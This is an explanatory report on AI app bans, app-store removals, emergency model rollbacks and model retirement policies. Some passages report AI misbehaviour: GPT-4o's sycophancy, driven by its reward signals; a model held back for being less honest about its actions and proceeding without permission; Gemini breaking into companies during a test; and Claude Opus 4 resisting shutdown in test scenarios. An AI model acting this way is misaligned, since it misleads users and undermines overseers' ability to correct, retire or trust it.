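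It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so such products may run without contacting DeepSeek's servers, and an app-store removal would not affect them. The wording is so broad, though, that an agency may find it hard to establish which of its suppliers used a DeepSeek model at some stage of development.

The DeepSeek order took almost three months to appear in the Federal Register after Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July. Agencies have 60 days to request an exemption or a delay, and they must monitor network traffic until they have removed everything the order covers. It does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or classified systems. Private citizens and companies can still use DeepSeek.

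### The Grok blocks of January 2026

The DeepSeek cases concerned harm to the chatbot's own users. In January 2026 governments acted against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, mainly to protect people other than its users. Users of X, the social network that offers Grok, had been asking it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images.

Indonesia announced a temporary restriction on Grok on 10 January (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*), and Malaysia followed a day later. They were the first countries to block Grok, according to Berry (2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). The Philippines joined them the following week.

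The blocks did not fully cut off access to Grok. *The Guardian* found that Grok's account on X was still answering users in Malaysia several days after the ban began. The authorities had restricted Grok but not the whole of X, where much of the abuse had taken place.

Access returned within about three weeks:

- **Malaysia** restored it after nearly two weeks. The country's communications regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, without explaining what those would involve, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).
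- **The Philippines** had restored it by 26 January, as ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reports. xAI had promised the government a version of Grok with no pornographic content.
- **Indonesia** restored it "conditionally" at the start of February, after X gave a written commitment to prevent misuse. ContentAsia dates the Indonesian return to late January as well, but The News, carrying a report by the agency AFP, quotes the ministry's own statement and is more likely to be right.

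xAI's main changes came in two stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

It is hard to tell how much of this the blocks caused. The first change came before any country had blocked Grok. By the time of the second, regulators in several larger markets were also pressing the company, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, but never did. The three blocks probably added to the pressure, but they were not its only source.

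The three Southeast Asian governments restored access to Grok largely on the basis of promises. Indonesian officials said they would keep supervising it and suspend it again if they found violations. The EU opened its own investigation in late January and left Grok online while it gathered evidence. An investigation protects the people in the photographs less immediately than a block does, but investigators can check whether the company's fixes work.

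### How app stores remove "nudify" apps

Apple and Google both ban "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, but the bans have not kept these apps out of their stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group within the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, found 55 of them on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store (*TTP Report*, 2026). People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million.

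After the researchers and the broadcaster CNBC contacted the companies, Apple removed 28 of the apps and Google suspended "several". The 28 were only about 60% of the apps on a list that outsiders had compiled for Apple. Apple later restored two of them, according to Techyes, a site that reposts technology news.

The researchers searched again in April. The Campaign for Accountability reported that the stores were still approving some nudify apps, and that their search suggestions and advertisements sometimes led people to these apps. Typing "AI NS" into Apple's store could bring up the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw", according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. The store's age ratings marked 31 of the apps as suitable for minors. This time Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven, again after outsiders contacted them.

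*Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* (Ticong, 2026) gives the total downloads for the April group as 483 million. The fall from 705 million isn't evidence of progress, because both figures are running totals for whichever apps the researchers found, and removing an app doesn't undo its downloads. A better measure would be how many people install any nudify app each month, before and after a round of removals.

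Removing nudify apps works poorly partly because they are easy to replace. Someone looking for one will probably accept any of them, whereas users of ChatGPT or DeepSeek notice when a store removes that particular product. Removing half the nudify apps may therefore barely reduce the supply. Stores could do more by checking apps before approval and by cleaning up their search suggestions and advertisements. In May 2026 a coalition of 55 US civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined the coalition.

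### How many people get around a block?

The best measurements come from Italy's ChatGPT ban, because it began suddenly and neighbouring countries had no ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures had moved in step with Italy's. After the ban, Italians searched more for tools to bypass censorship, and their use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose.

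They also tracked the work of more than 8,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italian developers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. The simplest explanation is that developers depended on ChatGPT, lost access to it, and regained access by the middle of the week, though some may instead have switched to another AI tool or gone back to working without one.

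*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, makes even the initial fall less certain. It used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more and better code after the ban. Experienced developers became less productive, but only on routine tasks. The evidence that people looked for ways around the block is therefore stronger than the evidence that losing ChatGPT hurt their work.

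Comparable figures for the DeepSeek and Grok cases are hard to find. Download counts alone would be weak evidence of a fall in use, because people who can't install an app may open the website instead. South Korea's suspension made DeepSeek somewhat less convenient for new users and barely affected existing ones. Italians lost the DeepSeek app but could use the same chatbot in a browser. The ChatGPT ban went further and cut off people who could not or would not use a VPN. It probably affected employers more than individuals, because a company can't easily tell its staff to evade a government order.

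How much evasion matters depends on who bears the risk. Someone in Italy who gets around a measure against DeepSeek mostly exposes their own data, and the authority has at least warned them, so a block that some people can evade may be good enough. When someone gets around a block on Grok to digitally undress a classmate in a photo, the harm falls on a person who had no say in it. The block will deter casual users, but protection has to come mainly from the company changing what its model will do.

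## How do companies take back a faulty model in an emergency?

Companies usually take back a faulty hosted model by sending users' requests to an earlier version. They may first change the model's standing instructions to limit the damage while they prepare the switch. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2026, recognising and tracing the fault was the slow part, taking from about two days to about a month. Users complained before either company had worked out what was wrong.

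### How a rollback works

A hosted model's public name rarely refers to one fixed set of weights. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, all under the same name. Each version has its own internal label, and routing software sends every message to servers running the version the company has chosen. To roll back a model, the company switches the routing to an earlier version, while users keep the same app and see the same model name.

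A staged release makes a rollback less disruptive. The company first gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's in an A/B test. If the results look good, it widens the share, ideally after a "soak period" long enough for slow faults to appear. Until the last stage, most people are still using the old version, so the company only has to move a small group back to it.

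The company also has to notice that something is wrong. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommends continuous logging and monitoring, with thresholds for action set in advance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that spread quickly, and human triggers for problems the monitoring misses. Thresholds are easy to set for error messages but much harder to set for fluent bad advice, because the software records each answer as a success.

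The quickest patch is often a new system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation. Changing it doesn't alter the model's weights and can take effect almost immediately. But if training has pushed the model towards some behaviour, an instruction to stop will probably only reduce it.

### Keeping a good version ready

A rollback requires an earlier version that the company trusts, enough machines to run it, and surrounding software that still works with it. Two OpenAI outages in 2026 show how a shortage of machines or incompatible software can cause trouble, although neither outage involved a faulty model.

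On 10 February, demand exceeded the capacity of a group of servers running GPT-5.2, and paying ChatGPT users received errors for about 105 minutes. During the repair, engineers briefly assigned incompatible capacity and had to remove it, which caused a smaller disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). A company that has given most of its machines to a new model could face a similar shortage when it tries to move all its users back to the old one.

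On 25 July a configuration update stopped an internal service from retrieving users' data, which disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex. Engineers restored the old configuration within 51 minutes. They then tried to block the faulty one, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system (OpenAI, 2026). About an hour and a half later an automated process reinstalled the faulty configuration, and the engineers had to roll it back again. A company therefore has to stop its own automation from reinstalling the faulty version.

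The first requirement is the hardest to check, because an older model may share the newer one's fault. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to arrange fallbacks for customers in advance, in case no version is safe to restore. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company withdraws its model completely and moves safety-critical customers to less capable systems or human operators.

Keeping an older model also helps when the new one works but users dislike it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users objected to losing control over which model answered them. OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for "pro users", according to Fortune (2025). It then retired the model from ChatGPT in 2026.

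### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two post-mortems on the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too flattering and agreeable. They describe in unusual detail how a large company came to release a faulty version and then withdrew it.

The fault came from training. OpenAI refines its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened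 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's earlier, shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says more simply that the company's mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

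The A/B test also looked good, but it was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a new training signal and as one of the measures in its A/B tests, and a model trained to get good ratings will tend to score well on them.

Accounts differ on how clearly some of OpenAI's expert testers expressed their doubts. OpenAI writes that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off to some testers, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management approved it because users in the A/B test returned more often.

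Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* notes that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Former testers may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to describe them as vague. In both accounts, the company let favourable user data outweigh its testers' judgement, which OpenAI called "the wrong call".

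The post-mortems and news reports give the following timeline, all in 2025.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and OpenAI begins two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly calls recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying" |
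| Late Sunday night | Engineers change the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Engineers start a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman announces that the rollback is complete for free users, with paying users still to follow |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second post-mortem and confirms that GPT-4o traffic now goes to the earlier version |

CTV News reported Altman's Sunday remark, and MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reported the announcement on Tuesday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, and OpenAI said it took that long to keep the service stable. OpenAI changed the prompt about two days after the update reached everyone.

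It is less certain that OpenAI restored a good version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says the restored model was from November 2024, while The Decoder reports that it was the March 2025 version. The March version is more likely, because OpenAI described the restored model as "the previous GPT-4o version" and had updated GPT-4o in late March.

If so, the restored version dated from around the time of an earlier warning. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people describing extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The rollback removed the worst version but may well have left a milder form of the same problem.

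OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before each release and to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B test results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, because it had not proactively announced the faulty one.

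The promise about blocking releases seems to have had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. In early 2025, by contrast, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress and rarely as a direct reason to block a launch.

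### Earlier and smaller withdrawals

Few other companies have published as much about a withdrawal, but several shorter accounts show what companies do when they have no replacement ready or when the fault is outside the model.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down. About a week later, the company accidentally reactivated Tay during testing and had to take it offline again. Meta's Galactica, released in November 2022 to help scientists find and write up research, produced convincing but false scientific text. Meta removed the public demo, but the weights remained available, so other people could still run the model.

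Google withdrew only part of a product in February 2024, when it temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launch. Users could still generate other images. The company acted after users shared historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google began restoring images of people in late August, using a newer image model.

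xAI's problem in July 2025 came mainly from the instructions it had given its chatbot. Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and, as Novak (2026), in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, recalls, called itself MechaHitler. xAI traced the posts to an update that had been active for about 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model. Among other things, the new instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The company temporarily disabled Grok's replies on X and removed the instructions. It had no need to restore an older model.

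Google made an even narrower withdrawal when it removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a website for trying out models. At the end of October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that Gemma had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from the website within days, saying it had built the models for developers and had never meant people to ask them factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and anyone could still download the weights. The removal probably protected casual users from false answers, but it didn't change the model.

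### Withdrawals in 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 concerns Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on Anthropic's models. Users complained for weeks that it was getting worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes to the software around the models were responsible:

- **Less reasoning by default.** On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because users had found that long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results and much faster answers. Users said they preferred better answers, and the company reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days.
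- **Lost reasoning.** On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working with little record of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after 15 days.
- **Shorter answers.** On 16 April it added an instruction limiting final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, after four days.

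Anthropic had to work out which part of the product was at fault, but it never needed to restore an older model, because the weights were not the cause. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

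The company's own tests did not help much at first. Code reviews and automated checks missed the reasoning bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Many employees were also using different versions of the program than the public was (InfoQ, 2026).

At least one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model uses another program. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. InfoQ points out that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis. But the analysis shows that customers can sometimes measure a decline if their software keeps detailed records.

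Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, and to add soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the models less capable. It also planned to have more employees use the public version. These are ordinary precautions in software engineering, but Anthropic's account suggests it had not applied them consistently to changes that looked minor, such as two sentences about answer length.

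Google acted much faster in July, after it added an image generator to Google Earth that let people place invented scenes on real satellite images. *Google Earth Halts AI Image Generation Within 48 Hours* (Nan, 2026) reports that BBC journalists used it to create a collapsed Eiffel Tower and Russian tanks in Kyiv. They also found ways around some of the checks meant to identify the images as artificial. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that human rights advocates and analysts who rely on satellite pictures objected strongly.

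Google withdrew Gemini image generation from Google Earth a day after announcing it. The company said it was "rolling back" the feature and mentioned screenshots that appeared to break its rules. *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google planned to restore the feature with stricter safeguards, so the withdrawal was a suspension in this report's terms.

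Meta also removed an AI feature from Instagram that July after criticism over privacy spread on social media, according to Lacsina in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. xAI's main reversal of the year came in January, when it restricted Grok's image editing under pressure from several governments.

### What makes companies act

Public complaints or embarrassment came before the company's response in nearly all of these cases. The table compares the eight with the clearest timelines.

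| Case | What drew attention to the fault | Time before the company acted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Abusive public posts | 16 hours | Shutdown |
| Galactica, 2022 | False scientific text shared online | Three days | Public demonstration removed |
| Gemini images, 2024 | Historically absurd pictures shared online | About three weeks | Images of people paused for about six months |
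| GPT-4o, 2025 | Complaints and mockery, alongside internal monitoring | About three days from the start of the release | New system prompt, then rollback |
| Grok, 2025 | Antisemitic public posts | About 16 hours | Replies disabled, instructions removed |
| Gemma, 2025 | A senator's complaint | Days after the complaint | Removed from one website |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Users' complaints | 4, 15 and 34 days | Two changes reversed, one bug fixed |
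| Google Earth, 2026 | Experts' objections and shared screenshots | Under two days | Feature paused |

Internal monitoring played some part in at least two cases. OpenAI was watching early usage of the GPT-4o update, but the data it watched included user feedback, so it is hard to tell whether the company would have acted as soon without the complaints. Anthropic removed the instruction about shorter answers because of a test it ran while investigating users' reports.

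Companies do not seem to have measured the harm before acting in any of the eight cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the GPT-4o update as endorsing harmful content, but OpenAI reversed it before anyone had established how many people it had hurt. Acting early was sensible, since waiting for proof of injury would have exposed more people. But the New York Times, as quoted by Slashdot, also found that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening".

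Companies reacted fastest when a single screenshot could prove the fault. An antisemitic post embarrasses a company immediately, while a gradual decline in programming ability can at first be mistaken for a few users' bad luck. But visibility is a poor guide to severity. A chatbot that reinforces one person's delusions in private may do more damage than a silly picture of a soldier, yet produce nothing that anyone wants to share. The emails Altman received in March 2025 were a sign of this less visible kind of fault, and OpenAI released a more flattering model the following month.

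The GPT-4o case slightly eases the worry of O'Brien and colleagues about widely used models, because within days OpenAI reversed an update used by hundreds of millions of people. But it had an earlier version to give them, so nobody lost the service. A company with no acceptable replacement would face a much harder decision.

These cases also exaggerate the role of publicity, because only withdrawals that became public can be counted. If a company's monitoring catches a fault in a small test group and engineers reverse the update overnight, outsiders may never hear of it. Companies can keep far more serious events quiet for months. Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, but Google confirmed this only in September, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies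 during cybersecurity test months ago*). An unannounced rollback is even easier to miss, since the model's public name can stay the same.

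## Why do companies retire old models, and does it reduce risk?

Companies retire old models mainly because each one takes up computing capacity and staff time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give a safety fault as the reason for any retirement in their published lists. Retiring a model can reduce risk if its replacement has better safeguards, but this benefit is mostly incidental because companies seem to choose which models to retire by age and usage.

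### Notice periods and fixed versions

Developers who build on a model through an API can usually choose between a fixed version and a moving name. A fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, stays the same until the company shuts it down. A moving name, such as gemini-flash-latest, points to whichever model the company currently prefers. Google switched that name to a different model in January 2026 and again in May.

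A fixed version protects a developer from unannounced changes, but the model then changes all at once on the shutdown date. Before that date the developer has to test the replacement, rewrite prompts that suited the old model and remove settings that the new one rejects. OpenAI, Anthropic (*Model deprecations*) and Google give developers very different amounts of time for this.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
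|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice promised** | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised versions; sometimes only two weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Varies by model |
| **Notice given in recent cases** | GPT-5: six months; GPT-4o: three months | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 11 days; Gemini 3.7 Flash: none |
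| **After the date** | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity | Requests fail | Google often sends requests to a newer model |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, half of what it promises in its policy for generally available models, and does not explain the difference on its deprecation page. Anthropic has shortened its notice periods towards its minimum. It gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement it announced in 2026.

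Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on the day it announced the change. On 18 September 2026 it also restricted the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users to save capacity. It told developers then that the models were "not deprecated", but deprecated the two main ones on 2 November. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) reports that requests to those two would go to newer models from 1 December, at the newer models' prices.

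Firerun argues that this kind of rerouting is worse than a shutdown. A shutdown produces an obvious error, whereas a rerouted app may keep returning answers from a model its developer never tested. That seems right when the developer has carefully tested the product with one model, but for a casual app, an answer from a newer model is probably better than no answer.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model can lose more, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the base model. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop its remaining self-service customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs, and anyone who misses that date can't simply repeat the training on a newer OpenAI model. Customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose it on 14 January.

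### One model, several end dates

A company can remove a model from its consumer app long before removing it from the API. GPT-5.1 lasted about four months in ChatGPT, but developers can use it until April 2027. Hong reports in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the list of models on Anthropic's claude.ai in May 2026. It stayed in the API until 30 November.

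Companies can also restrict access to a model without retiring it. Moon (2026) reports in *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* that free users of the Gemini app lost access to two model families in October.

Cloud companies that resell models may set their own retirement schedules, as Amazon and Google do for the Claude models they operate. Microsoft warned customers in 2025 that some models on its Azure cloud would have a retirement date but no deprecation period. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives 14 days' notice, though it may adjust this to fit the developer's schedule.

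GPT-4o has at least six end dates. The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and the Azure dates come from *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a page that tracks such notices.

| Where people used GPT-4o | Scheduled end |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for most users | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version that followed ChatGPT's | February 2026 |
| Azure, standard deployments | 31 March 2026 |
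| Custom chatbots built by business and education customers in ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 |
| Azure, other deployments | 1 October 2026 |
| API, two fixed versions from 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

A company that has "retired" a model may have removed it from only one product. For example, a developer could still build a companion app on GPT-4o months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT.

### The reasons companies give

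Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A server has to hold a model's weights in memory to answer requests, so even a model with few users ties up machines.

OpenAI emphasizes simplicity more. In an email to developers, posted by one of them as *Deprecation notice*, it described a group of 2026 shutdowns as a way to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* notes that every extra model also needs customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring.

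Safety appears in these policies mainly as background. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their newer models as safer and more capable. OpenAI also reserves the right to give shorter notice for "safety or compliance concerns", but it does not mark any retirement on its current list as a use of that exception.

### Does retirement reduce risk?

The safety case for retiring older models is that they tend to have weaker safeguards, and users have had longer to find ways around those safeguards. If a newer model refuses dangerous requests more reliably, people can easily switch to the old one while it remains available. Retirement also leaves a company with fewer models to monitor, so it can monitor each more closely.

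But a company that wanted to reduce risk would retire its riskiest models first, and a model's age is a poor guide to its risk. Newer models are usually more capable, so they can do more damage if their safeguards fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after releasing it, the earliest date its usual one-year guarantee allowed. The timing looks much more like a product schedule than a response to anything the model did.

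A replacement can also bring new faults. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on their company's own tests even after the team had adjusted its prompts. Another found that even the closest match in speed and quality, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell far short of the old model. Both developers wanted to keep the old model, and their complaints concern performance more than safety. Still, a business can't tell from a general benchmark whether a new model will do the job it needs done, and a new model may fail in ways that nobody has yet learned to watch for.

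Retiring hosted models also makes research harder. If a study finds that a hosted model flatters its users, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment once the model is gone. If a later study of a newer model gets a different result, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method made the difference. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback for comparative research. Open-weight models largely avoid it because researchers can keep their own copies, but those copies also make the models hard to recall.

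Retiring an old model probably reduces risk when the company knows the model has a particular weakness and has tested the replacement for it. Otherwise, the company is replacing familiar faults with unfamiliar ones.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best test of whether a company can retire a model that people have grown attached to. OpenAI had to roll back an April 2025 update that made the model flatter users, but many users liked GPT-4o for its warmth.

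OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. Nairametrics (2026) reports that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised ample notice before any future retirement.

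On 6 November 2025, while subscribers could still use GPT-4o, two legal groups sued OpenAI over the model in California. They filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to the Japanese case list *Let's Remember Who Did What*, which cites the Associated Press, the suits mainly allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases deeply distressing and said it was reviewing the complaints.

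On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days was short notice, especially since the company had announced GPT-5's retirement from ChatGPT three months ahead, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o when it did because it had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity. Only paying subscribers could select older models, so if OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users, the share among those who had a choice was higher.

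Some of those who remained were deeply attached. One user wrote on X that other models could say "I love you", but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Fortune reports that users found GPT-5.2 different partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. These users were therefore objecting in part to a change that made the new model safer.

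VentureBeat reports that one critic, Terre, argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that its users resisted its retirement. This argument has some merit, but it can't explain every protest. People also object when a company changes a tool they rely on for work, and some of GPT-4o's defenders wanted it for creative writing.

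User attachment delayed the retirement by about six months. OpenAI waited until use had fallen and it had a warmer substitute to offer. A company that urgently needed to withdraw a dangerous model would not have that time, and the loudest protests might come from the people most at risk. Sudden removal could also hurt people who depend on a chatbot emotionally, so a gradual transition may sometimes be safer.

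OpenAI continued to face lawsuits after the retirement. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reported another suit in July, by a man with bipolar disorder. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued the company, and private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits that week, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

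OpenAI also gave notice on 14 October that it would shut down GPT-4o in the API. Despite the timing, this seems more likely to have been a routine clean-up than a reaction to the lawsuits, because the notice covered GPT-4.1 and two smaller models too, and left all of them running for another three months.

### Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to store the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment. Anthropic said it would record any preferences the model has about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

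Two of its reasons are the costs to attached users and to researchers. The other two concern the models themselves.

The first of these is safety. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in fictional scenarios where it faced shutdown and replacement. The model argued for its continued existence, particularly when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left no ethical option, it sometimes turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors". If a more capable model behaved this way outside a test, trying to withdraw it could be dangerous. Anthropic hopes to reduce this risk partly through training and partly by making retirement less final. The benefit of making retirement less final is still largely a hope, since the commitments cite no experiment in which preserving weights changed a model's behaviour.

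Anthropic's other reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and retirement might affect them. The company does not claim that models do have these, but it thinks some cheap precautions are worth taking while the question is open.

Anthropic first tried the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers about its own retirement were mostly neutral. The answers included requests for a standard interview process and for more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic wrote a standard protocol and published a support page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

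Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying claude.ai subscribers can still use the model, and developers can request API access. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog and set up a newsletter, Claude's Corner, to publish the model's weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them.

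Anthropic did not promise to keep other models available in this way, and it retired seven more between February and November 2026. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point but has set no date.

### What critics say about the commitments

Some critics want Anthropic to do more. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the company's promises "excellent first steps" that go beyond anything other AI companies have done. But he argues that people still need practical access to older models, which storage alone doesn't give researchers.

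Starlight (2026) makes a stronger objection in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, which did not review it before publication. The essay presents evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, respond with strong aversion to the prospect of being deprecated. Newer models show much less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company that made them, in ways that damage them.

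Training may be a simpler explanation for the change in newer models, since Anthropic openly wants to train models to respond more positively to replacement. This makes the interviews hard to interpret. A calm answer might show that a model has no objection, or only that training has made such answers more likely. Anthropic itself warns that context and a model's trust in the company can bias the replies.

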